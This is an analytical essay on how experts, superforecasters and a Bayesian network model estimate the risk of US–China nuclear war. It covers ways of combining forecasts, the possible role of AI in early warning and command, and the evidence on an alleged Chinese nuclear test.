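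In about two-thirds of answers across the three workshops, participants thought a nuclear war was most likely to end with the adversary's regional use of nuclear weapons and least likely to reach a US state. The China workshop had the smallest share of answers this optimistic about stopping a nuclear war after the first explosion. It also had a relatively high share of answers in which the United States was the side more willing to take nuclear risks, which makes sense if the United States is losing the conventional war. Even so, participants generally gave little weight to the United States using nuclear weapons first, which is how the nuclear exchange in Johnson's flash war apparently begins.

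### Which step to work on

To find where a government could most usefully intervene, the researchers calculated what they call the return on risk reduction investment. This is the percentage by which the chance of all-out war falls if one of the probabilities p(m,n) falls by 1% of its value, for example from 10% to 9.9%.

The chance of each route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so cutting one step's probability by 1% cuts the risk from every route through that step by 1%. In the example, both routes use p(2,3), p(3,4) and p(4,5), so cutting any of these by 1% cuts the total risk by 1%. The jump p(0,2) carries 91% of the risk, so cutting it by 1% cuts the total by 0.91%. The same cut to p(0,1) reduces the total by only 0.09%.

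People can agree on these returns while disagreeing widely about the total. If a second person gives 1% to each of the same steps and to the jump, their estimate of the chance of all-out war is about 10,000 times lower, but the steps rank in the same order.

On average, the participants' estimates gave the highest returns to the last three steps, p(4,5), p(3,4) and p(2,3), partly because most routes have to pass through them. But hardly anyone knows how to make those steps less likely. At the second and third workshops, the researchers told each participant which step had the highest return by their own estimates and asked for one practical way to reduce its probability. Participants often struggled to answer, and most of the measures they proposed, such as hotlines and changes to declared nuclear policy, were probably ones they would have suggested before the exercise.

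The researchers recommend paying more attention to early nuclear alerts. The participants estimated that if an adversary alerts its nuclear forces, there is a 40% to 45% chance that it does so before another 100 people have died, so p(0,2) accounts for a fair amount of the risk. Governments also understand alerts much better than nuclear exchanges because they have real alerts to study.

This is sensible advice, but the calculation assumes that reducing one probability leaves the others unchanged. China might alert its forces to show resolve without killing anyone, or because it fears losing its weapons to an American attack. If the reason is fear and Washington merely talks China out of the alert, China's leaders will still be afraid, and perhaps quicker to shoot later. Removing the cause of the fear would be better, for instance by keeping American forces away from the bases of China's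 missile submarines. The ladder also has no threshold for an American alert, although that is what triggers the machines in "Artificial Escalation".

The Carnegie study can't measure the benefit of preventing a crisis, since every scenario starts with one. The Harvard nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn considers prevention the key step. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) divides the path into peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use, and argues that any military crisis between nuclear powers is dangerous. The Carnegie measure supports this view. If the ladder had another step at the bottom, from peace to crisis, every route would pass through it, so its return would be as high as that of any step above. Governments also have many more ways to prevent a crisis than to stop a nuclear exchange.

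### A survey of 151 people

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, ran a larger survey on a broader question. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters twice between March and August 2024. Typical respondents spent nine hours on the two surveys. The main question was how likely a "nuclear catastrophe" is by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The researchers also asked 401 members of the public.

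| Group | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

These people disagreed a lot, but much less than the participants in the Carnegie workshops. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the method probably explains some of the difference. People who give five separate probabilities may never notice that the product is absurdly small, which would be obvious if they gave it as a single probability. The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters is consistent with Carnegie's finding on expertise, because a gap that size would have been too small to detect with about a dozen people per workshop and answers many orders of magnitude apart.

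The survey also asked how likely certain events were before 2030 and how much each would change the risk of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and thought it would make a catastrophe 2.3 times as likely. Superforecasters gave it a 19% chance and a multiplier of 1.9. For fighting between the United States and China that kills more than 500 people in a year, experts gave a 10% chance and a multiplier of 1.8, and superforecasters gave 6% and 2. Oddly, experts thought an invasion of Taiwan would raise the risk more than fighting between the two nuclear powers, though they may have expected an invasion to lead to a much bigger war. The multipliers come from only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters.

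The 2.3 is also hard to square with another answer. Asked which conflict would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened, the median expert gave the United States and China 10%, or 15% among the dozen who had chosen that pair as their area. Suppose the share is 15%, every one of those catastrophes follows an invasion of Taiwan, and an invasion has no effect on other wars. An invasion would then multiply the total risk by

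(0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) / 0.25 = 1.45

The figure would reach 2.3 only if an invasion also made nuclear war in places like Korea or Europe much more likely. Some experts may believe it would, but medians from different questions need not be consistent with each other. A third of all participants also gave at least one set of conditional answers that contradicted itself or their written reasons, and the researchers dropped those sets.

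The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This counts against the argument that AI will destabilize deterrence by finding submarines, but perhaps less than it seems to, because participants were forecasting worldwide risk, most of which has nothing to do with China's submarines.

### What six policies might achieve

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how much six policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They told participants to count only each policy's own effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. This makes the answers more useful for choosing confidence-building measures than any of the 2022 forecasts from IST and Metaculus.

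| Policy | Risk reduction, experts | Risk reduction, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis communications network for leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by all nuclear-armed states of how they might launch by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| A joint framework for judging the risk of AI in nuclear command, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
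| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| A ban on producing material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

The gap between the two groups is widest for the AI policy. Experts expected it to help as much as the reviews, and thought it more likely to happen than any of the other five. The median superforecaster expected it to lower the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.04 percentage points. Nobody in either group thought the AI policy would increase the risk, but about a tenth of participants thought ending the president's sole authority would, because it might slow the United States down in a crisis or make its threats less believable.

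Multiplying the experts' separate figures would give a 65% reduction, so they apparently thought the policies would partly duplicate each other. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives only 36%, less than the 42% they gave the whole package, so they may have thought some of the policies would work better together.

Ten experts also assessed a regular high-level nuclear dialogue between the United States and China. They thought it would reduce the worldwide risk by 25%, as much as the crisis network, and gave it a 45% chance of happening. This is a very small sample. The survey was also available only in English and had hardly any participants from East Asia, so these are mostly outsiders' views of how China would behave.

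### Crowd estimates for the United States and China

Metaculus has more direct estimates. In November 2025, the median forecasts on will_aldred's question about nuclear conflict were 1% before 2030 and 1.5% before 2035. The first figure is close to the 1.3% that Hu and colleagues report, but both are medians, which can be close even when individual forecasts differ widely.

The two Metaculus figures are a little strange together, since they imply twice as much risk in the four years before 2030 as in the five years after. Forecasters may think the late 2020s are the most dangerous period for Taiwan, or they may not have thought hard about the difference between two very small numbers.

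Estimates of conventional war vary more. In *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021), 575 forecasters gave a 15% chance. A group of 22 forecasters answered a pair of conditional questions about the same war and gave about 5% whether or not the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan. If nuclear conflict could only start from such a war, a 1.5% chance of nuclear conflict would mean that a war has a 10% chance of going nuclear by the larger group's estimate and a 30% chance by the smaller group's. Planners would need to know which estimate is right, but they can't determine that from the website.

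Some surveys don't ask for probabilities, but their results are easy to misread as probabilities. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report that 40% of the 447 experts they surveyed foresee another world war within ten years. That is the share of experts who expect a war, not a 40% chance of war. If 40% of the experts thought the chance was 51% and the rest thought it was 1%, the average estimate would be 21%. If all of them thought it was 45%, perhaps none would say they foresee a war.

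### Whether the disagreement makes the numbers useless

In *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war*, Beres argues that probabilities have to be based on how often similar events have happened, so nobody can scientifically predict anything about a nuclear war. That is one theory of probability, and it rules out every estimate in this field. But Beres still calls nuclear war plausible, which is also a judgment about its likelihood, but one too vague to compare with anyone else's.

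Leaders estimate the chance of nuclear escalation whether or not they have data. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three, according to Bunn. Former secretary of state Antony Blinken said that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons was serious, and that such fears had helped make Washington reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

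In an essay for Metaculus, James Acton recalls expressing skepticism in March 2022 about efforts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use, though not about forecasting in general. Acton, Kwong and Bartoux answer such doubts in their later Carnegie Endowment study by arguing that the uncertainty comes mainly from escalation itself, which nobody understands well. They think giving up on forecasting would only let analysts and officials forget how little they know.

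The researchers are right that the disagreement is worth knowing about, but they probably attribute too much of it to escalation itself. Some participants didn't understand conditional probabilities at the start of the workshops, and some still struggled with the exercise after an explanation and practice. Multiplying five uncertain estimates also produces a much wider spread of results than asking for a single estimate. The researchers regret using a different pair of countries at each workshop, because this made it impossible to tell whether a different group would have answered the same questions differently. They also say they are somewhat disappointed that the exercise did so little to advance the debate over how to reduce the risk.

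A language model can produce much more exact numbers. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had GPT-5.1 simulate a confrontation between the United States and China 100 times for each future scenario, and reported that the United States used nuclear weapons first in roughly 5% of cases. But repeating the simulation is closer to asking one participant the same question 100 times than to asking 100 participants.

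The Carnegie figures help show what people are afraid of, but they are useless as odds of war. Suppose two advisers each see a 1% chance of nuclear war, but one attributes all of it to a false alarm and the other to China losing a war over Taiwan. Better warning systems would reassure only the first. If each is right about one danger and overlooks the other, the real risk is closer to 2% than to their average of 1%. The researchers therefore advise leaders to ask their advisers, separately if possible, which route to war they consider most likely. They also want intelligence agencies to report the range of individual estimates behind any agreed number.

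## Combining the trends in one probability model

The Carnegie workshops took each crisis as given. A planner also needs to know how likely the crises are and how the risks from Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea add up. The Open Nuclear Network and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, combined these probabilities in one model, which produced the 1.3% estimate of nuclear use by 2030. The report by Hu and colleagues is dated 2025, but the network's *Publications and Analyses* page gives its publication date as March 17, 2026.

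The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by arrows. An arrow from one event to another means that the first changes the probability of the second. Each event has a table with its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. As Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, explain, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of one entry from each table. If a trigger T affects deployment D, and D affects nuclear use U, then

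P(T and D and U) = P(T) × P(D|T) × P(U|D)

T doesn't appear in the last factor because the model assumes that once a forecaster knows whether D happened, T makes no further difference to U. Leaving out arrows like the one from T to U greatly reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, but a chain of ten needs only 19 probabilities. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong claim about the world, which matters a great deal here.

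### How the participants built the network

The organizers recruited twenty subject experts and professional forecasters, trained them in forecasting, and held two workshops. They first asked the participants to estimate the chance of a US–China nuclear exchange before 2030, assuming no major change in policy. The combined estimate was 1.3%.

Hu and colleagues say that this closely matches a 1% estimate in the 2024 survey. The match means little, because only the superforecasters gave that estimate, and it was for a catastrophe anywhere in the world by 2045.

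Participants then used an anonymous online platform to propose, debate and vote on what could lead to an exchange. They chose the deployment of US nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific as the most important factor. In a second vote, they picked the events most likely to cause that deployment. Each participant then gave a probability for every event and link, and the organizers combined the answers with equal weights. The arrows in the finished network run forward from regional crises to the deployment to the exchange, although participants worked backward from the exchange.

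The definitions of nuclear use and forward deployment are loose. The report counts any nuclear use between the two countries, by either side and of any size, but participants were asked about an "exchange", so some may have left out a single unanswered warning shot. Hu and colleagues mention submarine port visits as a limited form of forward deployment, but these visits are too common for an event with a 3.8% chance in quiet times, so participants presumably had something more permanent in mind.

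### Reproducing the numbers

The last column of the table is each trigger's probability multiplied by how much the trigger raises the chance of deployment above 3.8%. The other figures come from the report or follow directly from it.

| Trigger before 2030 | Probability | Chance of US deployment if it happens | Chance of nuclear use if it happens | Added to the chance of deployment (percentage points) |
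|---|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks Taiwan and gains control | 4% | 38% | 2.0% | 1.4 |
| China attacks Taiwan and doesn't gain control | 7% | 15% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| War between North and South Korea, 100 dead | 9.2% | 19% | 1.6% | 1.4 |
| Japan fights North Korea or China, 100 dead | 4% | 12% | 1.4% | 0.3 |
| China and the Philippines fight, 100 dead | 11% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 0.6 |
| China drives a rival off a South China Sea outpost | 15% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.7 |
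| China renounces no first use | 7.9% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.4 |
| The United States or China tests a nuclear weapon | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.3 |
| China and India fight, 1,000 dead | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 0.1 |
| None of these | | 3.8% | 1.2% | |

The whole calculation rests on two conditional probabilities of nuclear use, 3.4% with a US deployment in the region and 1.1% without one. If China takes Taiwan, the chance of deployment is 38%, so the chance of nuclear use is

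0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% = 2.0%

The other figures in that column follow in the same way, apart from small differences that rounding can explain.

The chance of deployment in the Taiwan branch takes one more step. Participants gave an attack an 11% chance, and gave China a 36% chance of gaining control if it attacks. Combining the three possible outcomes gives

0.89 × 3.8% + 0.11 × 0.36 × 38% + 0.11 × 0.64 × 15% = 5.9%

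which the report rounds to 6%. One of the report's tables lists 38% for a Taiwan conflict in general, but that figure applies only if China wins. Averaged over both outcomes, an attack gives a 23% chance of deployment, not far above Korea's 19%.

The 6% isn't the overall chance of deployment either, because it leaves out the other seven triggers. Adding up the last column gives about 6 points on top of the 3.8%, or just under 10%. This slightly overcounts cases in which two triggers both lead to deployment. For independent causes with probabilities x and y, the correct total is x + y − xy, one of the rules that Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, match to the situations where they apply. Applied to every trigger, it gives 9.6%, and nuclear use then comes to

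0.096 × 3.4% + 0.904 × 1.1% = 1.3%

This equals the participants' first answer but doesn't independently confirm it, because the same people supplied the numbers and Hu and colleagues anchored the model on that answer.

### Why Taiwan matters so little in the model

Every trigger in the network affects nuclear use only by making the US more likely to deploy nuclear weapons to the region. If China invades Taiwan and the US doesn't deploy them, the chance of nuclear use is 1.1%, the same as without an invasion. Even if every trigger happened at once, the chance could not exceed 3.4%.

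This is hard to believe. A war over Taiwan could turn nuclear through a Chinese warning shot, or through American missiles and bombers based in the United States. Hu and colleagues expect the United States to fight in such a war, and warn that Beijing could mistake even careful American support for a first strike. The participants may well have agreed, but the report's method didn't involve asking them for the chance of nuclear use given an invasion, so the 2.0% comes from the diagram rather than from anyone's forecast.

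Running the network in reverse makes the problem clearer. If a nuclear exchange has happened, these numbers imply about a 75% chance that the United States had not deployed nuclear weapons in the region. They also imply only a 14% chance that China had attacked Taiwan, up from 11% without that information. Few specialists would accept that six out of seven nuclear exchanges would happen without a war over Taiwan.

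If half of the 1.3% came from wars over Taiwan, each such war would have about a 6% chance of going nuclear, three or four times what the table shows. Raising the probability of a war over Taiwan from 11% to the 25% that experts gave in the 2024 survey increases the model's overall risk by only 0.06 percentage points.

The model also gives a Chinese victory more nuclear risk than a Chinese defeat, on the assumption that Washington is more likely to deploy weapons after losing the island. This ranking is doubtful. Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, ran a Taiwan wargame 15 times and found the greatest pressure for nuclear use when China's invasion was about to fail and might endanger Communist Party rule. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the American team used nuclear weapons first in only one game, and three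 games ended in mutual annihilation. Those counts aren't probabilities of real events, but it is easy to understand why a losing China would face this pressure, and the network has no arrow for it.

The model therefore doesn't explain most of the 1.3% risk. The risk is 1.2% if none of the triggers happens and 1.1% if the United States also deploys no nuclear weapons in the region. A promise never to deploy them would lower the total by at most about 0.2 percentage points, and by less if deployment is mainly a sign that relations have already collapsed. The promise could also raise the risk if deployments deter war, as their supporters argue. They say visible weapons show resolve, and weapons on allied territory let Washington answer a regional attack without a general nuclear war. Critics reply that the same weapons look like preparations for a disarming strike, and that many Chinese specialists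 don't believe a nuclear war would stay limited.

### Independent triggers

Hu and colleagues treat the triggers as independent to keep the model manageable. Under that assumption, there is about a 52% chance that at least one happens before 2030. But some are plainly connected. If China drove Philippine troops off an outpost, a deadly fight with the Philippines would almost certainly become more likely. Participants also noted that a war in Korea could tie down American forces and tempt Beijing to act elsewhere.

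Dropping this assumption properly would require many more forecasts. With three possible outcomes for Taiwan and two for each of the other seven triggers, the table for deployment has 384 rows. Participants could not have filled it in, so the model needs a rule for combining triggers. If China took Taiwan during a war in Korea, the rule for independent causes would give a 48% chance of deployment and a 2.2% chance of nuclear use.

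Hu and colleagues warn that simultaneous crises may be far more dangerous than the sum of separate ones. They are probably right, but their network couldn't represent this even with arrows between the crises, because each crisis would still affect nuclear use only through deployment. The lack of direct arrows from the crises to nuclear use matters much more than the lack of arrows between them.

### Combining twenty people's answers

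The organizers combined the answers by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. For the five answers used earlier to illustrate the median (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%), the geometric mean is 1.2%, compared with a median of 1% and an average of 6.7%.

Hu and colleagues say the geometric mean reduces the influence of outliers, but that holds mainly for high ones. If the lowest of the five answers were 0.0001%, the geometric mean would drop to 0.3%, while the median would stay at 1% and the average would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. This matters for nuclear forecasts because some of the Carnegie participants gave numbers far smaller than 0.0001%.

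Statisticians often prefer a similar method, the logarithmic pool, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes as the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), it combines forecasts of 0.1% and 50% into about 3%. A plain geometric mean gives a 2.2% chance that the event happens and a 71% chance that it doesn't, which don't add up to 100%. The difference between the two methods is small for rare events but could matter for a figure like 38%.

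The choice between a geometric mean and an ordinary average matters more. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies, while the logarithmic pool is correct when, for example, the forecasts repeat the same evidence. The twenty participants had mostly read the same news, which favors the logarithmic pool. But suppose half of them thought deterrence was robust and put the risk at 0.1%, while the other half thought it was fragile and said 5%. Their forecasts would then describe alternative cases, and the average of about 2.6% would be a better summary than the geometric mean of 0.7%. Hu and colleagues publish only the combined figures, so readers can't tell how far the participants disagreed or how much the choice of rule affected the 1.3%.

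Combining each link separately can also make the result depend on which way the arrows are drawn. Pennock and Wellman give an example with two people and two events. Averaging the two people's tables gives the second event a 52.5% chance if the arrow runs from the first event to the second, but 63% if it runs the other way, although neither person has changed their mind. They prove that no rule for combining tables one by one avoids this kind of inconsistency unless it ignores everyone but one person or departs from views that everyone shares. A cleaner procedure would calculate the risk of nuclear use from each participant's own answers and combine only the final results. It would also show whether the people who most expected a deployment were the ones who most feared it.

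### The authors' limits and their defense

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model deliberately follows a single route and leaves out cyber operations, strikes on leaders, unstable leadership and failures of early warning. These factors could interact with the modeled route or override it. They also acknowledge that the network can't represent feedback, such as each side's preparations alarming the other, and that they didn't give more weight to participants with better records.

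They also say that the results are meant for comparing pathways and setting priorities, not as standalone estimates of the chance of war. That defense is reasonable for some comparisons. The participants were probably right that Washington is more likely to move nuclear weapons after losing Taiwan than after a border war between China and India. But since every trigger in the model works through deployment, ranking the triggers shows only which ones are more likely to prompt a deployment. It can't show which crisis is most likely to end in nuclear war, or compare deployment with the routes the model leaves out. The report's summary also presents the 1.3% as a baseline risk and cites its agreement with earlier estimates, which encourages readers to treat it as a forecast despite the stated purpose of the results.

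A network like this may be most useful during a crisis, because analysts can enter what has happened and see how the other probabilities change. In Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025), James Newport of the Swift Centre describes producing forecasts within 12 hours during tensions between India and Pakistan and the conflict between Israel and Iran. For a war over Taiwan, however, this network's estimate would reach 2.0% at most and stay there unless the United States deployed nuclear weapons.

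### What an AI version would need

AI would matter most through false warnings and attacks on nuclear command, but the model has no events for either. Participants may have considered them in their overall forecast, in which case the 1.1% that remains without a deployment includes them. An AI version of the model would have to add them as separate events.

| Event to add | What would affect it | What it would affect |
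|---|---|---|
| The United States or China relies on AI to interpret warnings (one event for each) | Hostility between the governments, a crisis that rushes systems into service | False alarms, time left to check them |
| A warning system reports an attack that isn't happening | AI errors, unusual military activity, tampering with data | The decision to launch |
| Nobody disproves the report in time | Missile flight times, a working hotline, trust in the AI | The decision to launch |
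| An AI cyber operation gets into nuclear command | A crisis, how freely each side lets its agents act | False alarms, fear of a disarming strike |
| A government believes its rival can find its missiles | The rival's AI surveillance and missile defenses | Launch on warning, the decision to launch |
| Autonomous weapons attack without an order | A crisis, the limits that commanders set | A wider conventional war |

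The network would also need a direct arrow from a war over Taiwan to nuclear use, because such a war would put nuclear command at risk even without AI. The International Institute for Strategic Studies expects both militaries to attack each other's command and communications hubs, Torode and Yong reported for Reuters in May 2026. The network should keep US missile deployment and give it an extra arrow, since missiles based near China would leave Chinese leaders less time to check an alarm.

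An AI race could affect several of these events at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race gives governments less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements, so it might weaken the hotline while speeding up the adoption of AI. If the network left out the race as a common cause, it would treat a weaker hotline and faster adoption as independent and understate the chance of both happening together.

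SIPRI asks whether military AI creates new risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation altogether. In a Bayesian network, analysts can represent a new risk by adding an event, and a worsened risk just by changing the numbers in an existing table. A change in the nature of escalation may not fit at all, because a Bayesian network can't contain loops like the spiral of alerts in Johnson's Starfire story. Analysts can get around this by repeating the events for each hour of the crisis, though this makes the network much larger.

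Even the direction of some links is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the dangers of AI will make leaders more careful about where they use it. Exact probabilities for these links would mostly be guesses because there is so little public evidence on AI in either country's early-warning systems.

Analysts can learn from the diagram before they fill in the tables. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) avoids putting numbers on how smaller wars might lead to a loss of control over AI, because such numbers would be falsely precise. Instead, it assesses each pathway by how plausible it is, whether it adds anything new and how severe the result would be, and gives priority to variables that appear in several pathways. By that standard, the failure to disprove a false alarm in time deserves priority, because it could allow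 an AI error, a cyberattack or a fault in old equipment to lead to a launch.

### The recommendations

Hu and colleagues adapted their four recommendations from the findings of the 2024 survey. They didn't ask the workshop participants how to reduce the risk, so the workshops provide no evidence that any of these measures would work.

- A crisis channel between the two countries would connect regional commanders and national leaders, send automatic alerts about risky force movements, and help both sides verify ambiguous events such as collisions or possible missile launches.
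- Retired military planners and civilian strategists would review recent bomber and submarine movements in peacetime, to identify those that the other side could mistake for a first strike.
- The two countries would hold regular joint exercises on crises over Taiwan or the South China Sea, with poor communications and little time.
- In a crisis, both would pledge not to bring tactical or regional nuclear weapons into the conflict zone, and would suspend visible moves such as bomber flights and submarine port calls.

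Only the last follows directly from the model, because it would make deployment less likely. Washington might refuse it for that reason, since its allies would most want American nuclear weapons nearby during a crisis. The case for the crisis channel is stronger because it could help disprove a false report of a missile launch, although the model doesn't cover this benefit. The channel's automatic alerts would need care, because a faulty message about bombers on the move could cause the kind of alarm the channel is supposed to settle.

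## What has happened to the forecasts since 2022

Most of the questions that IST and Metaculus asked in September 2022 run until January 1, 2028. A question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens but can resolve no only at the deadline, so the forecasters' record is still incomplete as of December 2026.

| Trend | 2022 forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in nuclear command | United States 20%, China 15% | Neither government has confirmed one, and reports published up to January 2038 still count |
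| Armed naval drones | Median dates September 2025 (United States) and May 2026 (China) | Both dates have passed, and the forecasts run to January 2028 |
| China's share of high-impact AI papers | 30% in 2027 | The year in question hasn't started |
| Chinese military action with five deaths | 27% | A clash before 2028 would still count |
| US–China incident with military casualties | 19% | Probably still open |
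| China abandons no first use | 5% | The policy is still in force |
| Chinese nuclear test | 8% | Washington alleges a test in June 2020, before the question was written |

Neither CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, from October 2026, nor an Associated Press report on the Shenzhen summit mentions a deadly clash between American and Chinese forces, which would have been hard to keep out of the news. This is only indirect evidence that none occurred, and it is weaker still for the question on contested territory, because five deaths on a Himalayan ridge would attract much less attention.

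If neither event has happened yet and the yearly risk hasn't changed, the probability of Chinese military action falls from 27% to about 6% for the remaining thirteen months, and the probability of a US–China incident falls from 19% to about 4%. A forecaster who still gives the original figures must think the yearly risk has grown several times over.

The forecasts for naval drones are hard to prove wrong. The middle half of the American forecast runs from May 2024 to November 2027, so a first deployment at almost any time in those three and a half years would make the forecast look successful. Footage of a drone boat firing a missile isn't enough to count as a deployment if the boat was being tested or taking part in an exercise.

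The question on nuclear command is outdated for a different reason. Wehsener and colleagues published it two months before ChatGPT came out, and their list of tasks includes removing noise from signals and planning missile trajectories, but not summarizing intelligence or advising commanders. So a military could use language models throughout its nuclear headquarters without the question resolving as "yes".

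### No first use

China reaffirmed its policy of no first use in its arms control white paper of November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper Beijing's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years. In the text published by China Daily, the government describes its commitment to the policy as the most practical form of transparency. China's disarmament ambassador repeated in October 2026 that the policy would not change.

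Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has departed from its no-first-use pledge. But they also report that Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. That is hard to reconcile with a pledge that applies "under any circumstances". These remarks don't affect the forecast, because the question requires a formal statement that nobody retracts within a week.

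Military practice can also change while the promise stays the same. In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion was told that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such drills don't prove a change of policy, and it is unclear from reports of the exercise whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. If they were, the battalion was practicing launch on warning, which makes false alarms so dangerous.

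The 5% forecast will probably look good in January 2028, but it only covers what Chinese officials say in peacetime, not what they would do while losing a war. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule.

### The alleged nuclear test

On October 30, 2025, Trump said that the United States, which had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He added that China was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

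Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first time the United States directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion however small, but neither has ratified it. A 2019 American report said that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not conclude that any of them broke the treaty.

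China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. DiNanno mentioned Trump's announcement just before raising the Chinese tests, which makes that suspicion understandable but doesn't show that the accusation is false.

The public evidence for the alleged Chinese nuclear test is one small seismic event. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

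Seismologists can often tell explosions from earthquakes by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found that this event's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But the signal was weak, and NORSAR had good data from only one station. It warned that a natural earthquake can look the same under those conditions, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

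The CTBTO, the treaty's monitoring organization, detected two very small events 12 seconds apart but said it couldn't determine their cause from these data alone. Its network can reliably detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP, takes the accusation more seriously. It argues that the double signal fits neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast. If China had set off a bomb in a large underground cavern, the cavern could have collapsed seconds later and caused the second tremor. This is possible, but NORSAR's specialists, who studied the seismic waves themselves, didn't rule out an earthquake.

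A cavern would also have muffled the explosion, a technique called decoupling. The State Department's estimate of 10 tons assumes that the bomb went off in hard rock with no cavern around it, as New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* points out. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield would have been

10 tons × 20 to 40 = 200 to 400 tons

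The largest recorded reduction in a nuclear test's seismic signal from detonating it in an underground cavity is a factor of 70, but that test was in salt, and China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock.

Rombach argues that the blast was probably nuclear because 200 to 400 tons is too much for the chemical explosions that the treaty allows. This is partly circular, because that yield follows only if one assumes the blast was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavern that muffled its seismic signal. Without a cavern, Yeaw's own figures would also fit about five tons of ordinary explosive. So even if the event was an explosion, the seismic record can't show that it was nuclear.

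Radioactive particles or gases would be much better evidence. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, notes that nobody had announced finding any. The United States may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did.

China has a motive to test because it would learn more from each new test than the United States would. It has carried out only 45 known tests, with fairly crude instruments, while the United States has carried out more than a thousand. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that tests with yields of 100 to 1,000 tons of TNT could help a country improve its warhead designs, while smaller tests are useful mainly for safety and simple low-yield weapons. Rombach thinks China may want small tactical warheads that would give it more nuclear options in a war over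 Taiwan.

Satellite pictures also show new tunnels, drill rigs and buildings at Lop Nur. They show that China can test there, or soon will be able to, but not that it has done so. Rombach notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

### How the question could stay disputed

The alleged test can't make the 2022 question resolve yes, because it predates the question by more than two years. It still matters for the forecast because a country that tested secretly in 2020 is more likely to have tested again. DiNanno spoke of tests in the plural, and Rombach reads Washington's statements as describing a continuing program. A test between September 2022 and the end of 2027 would count if the question's judge recognized it.

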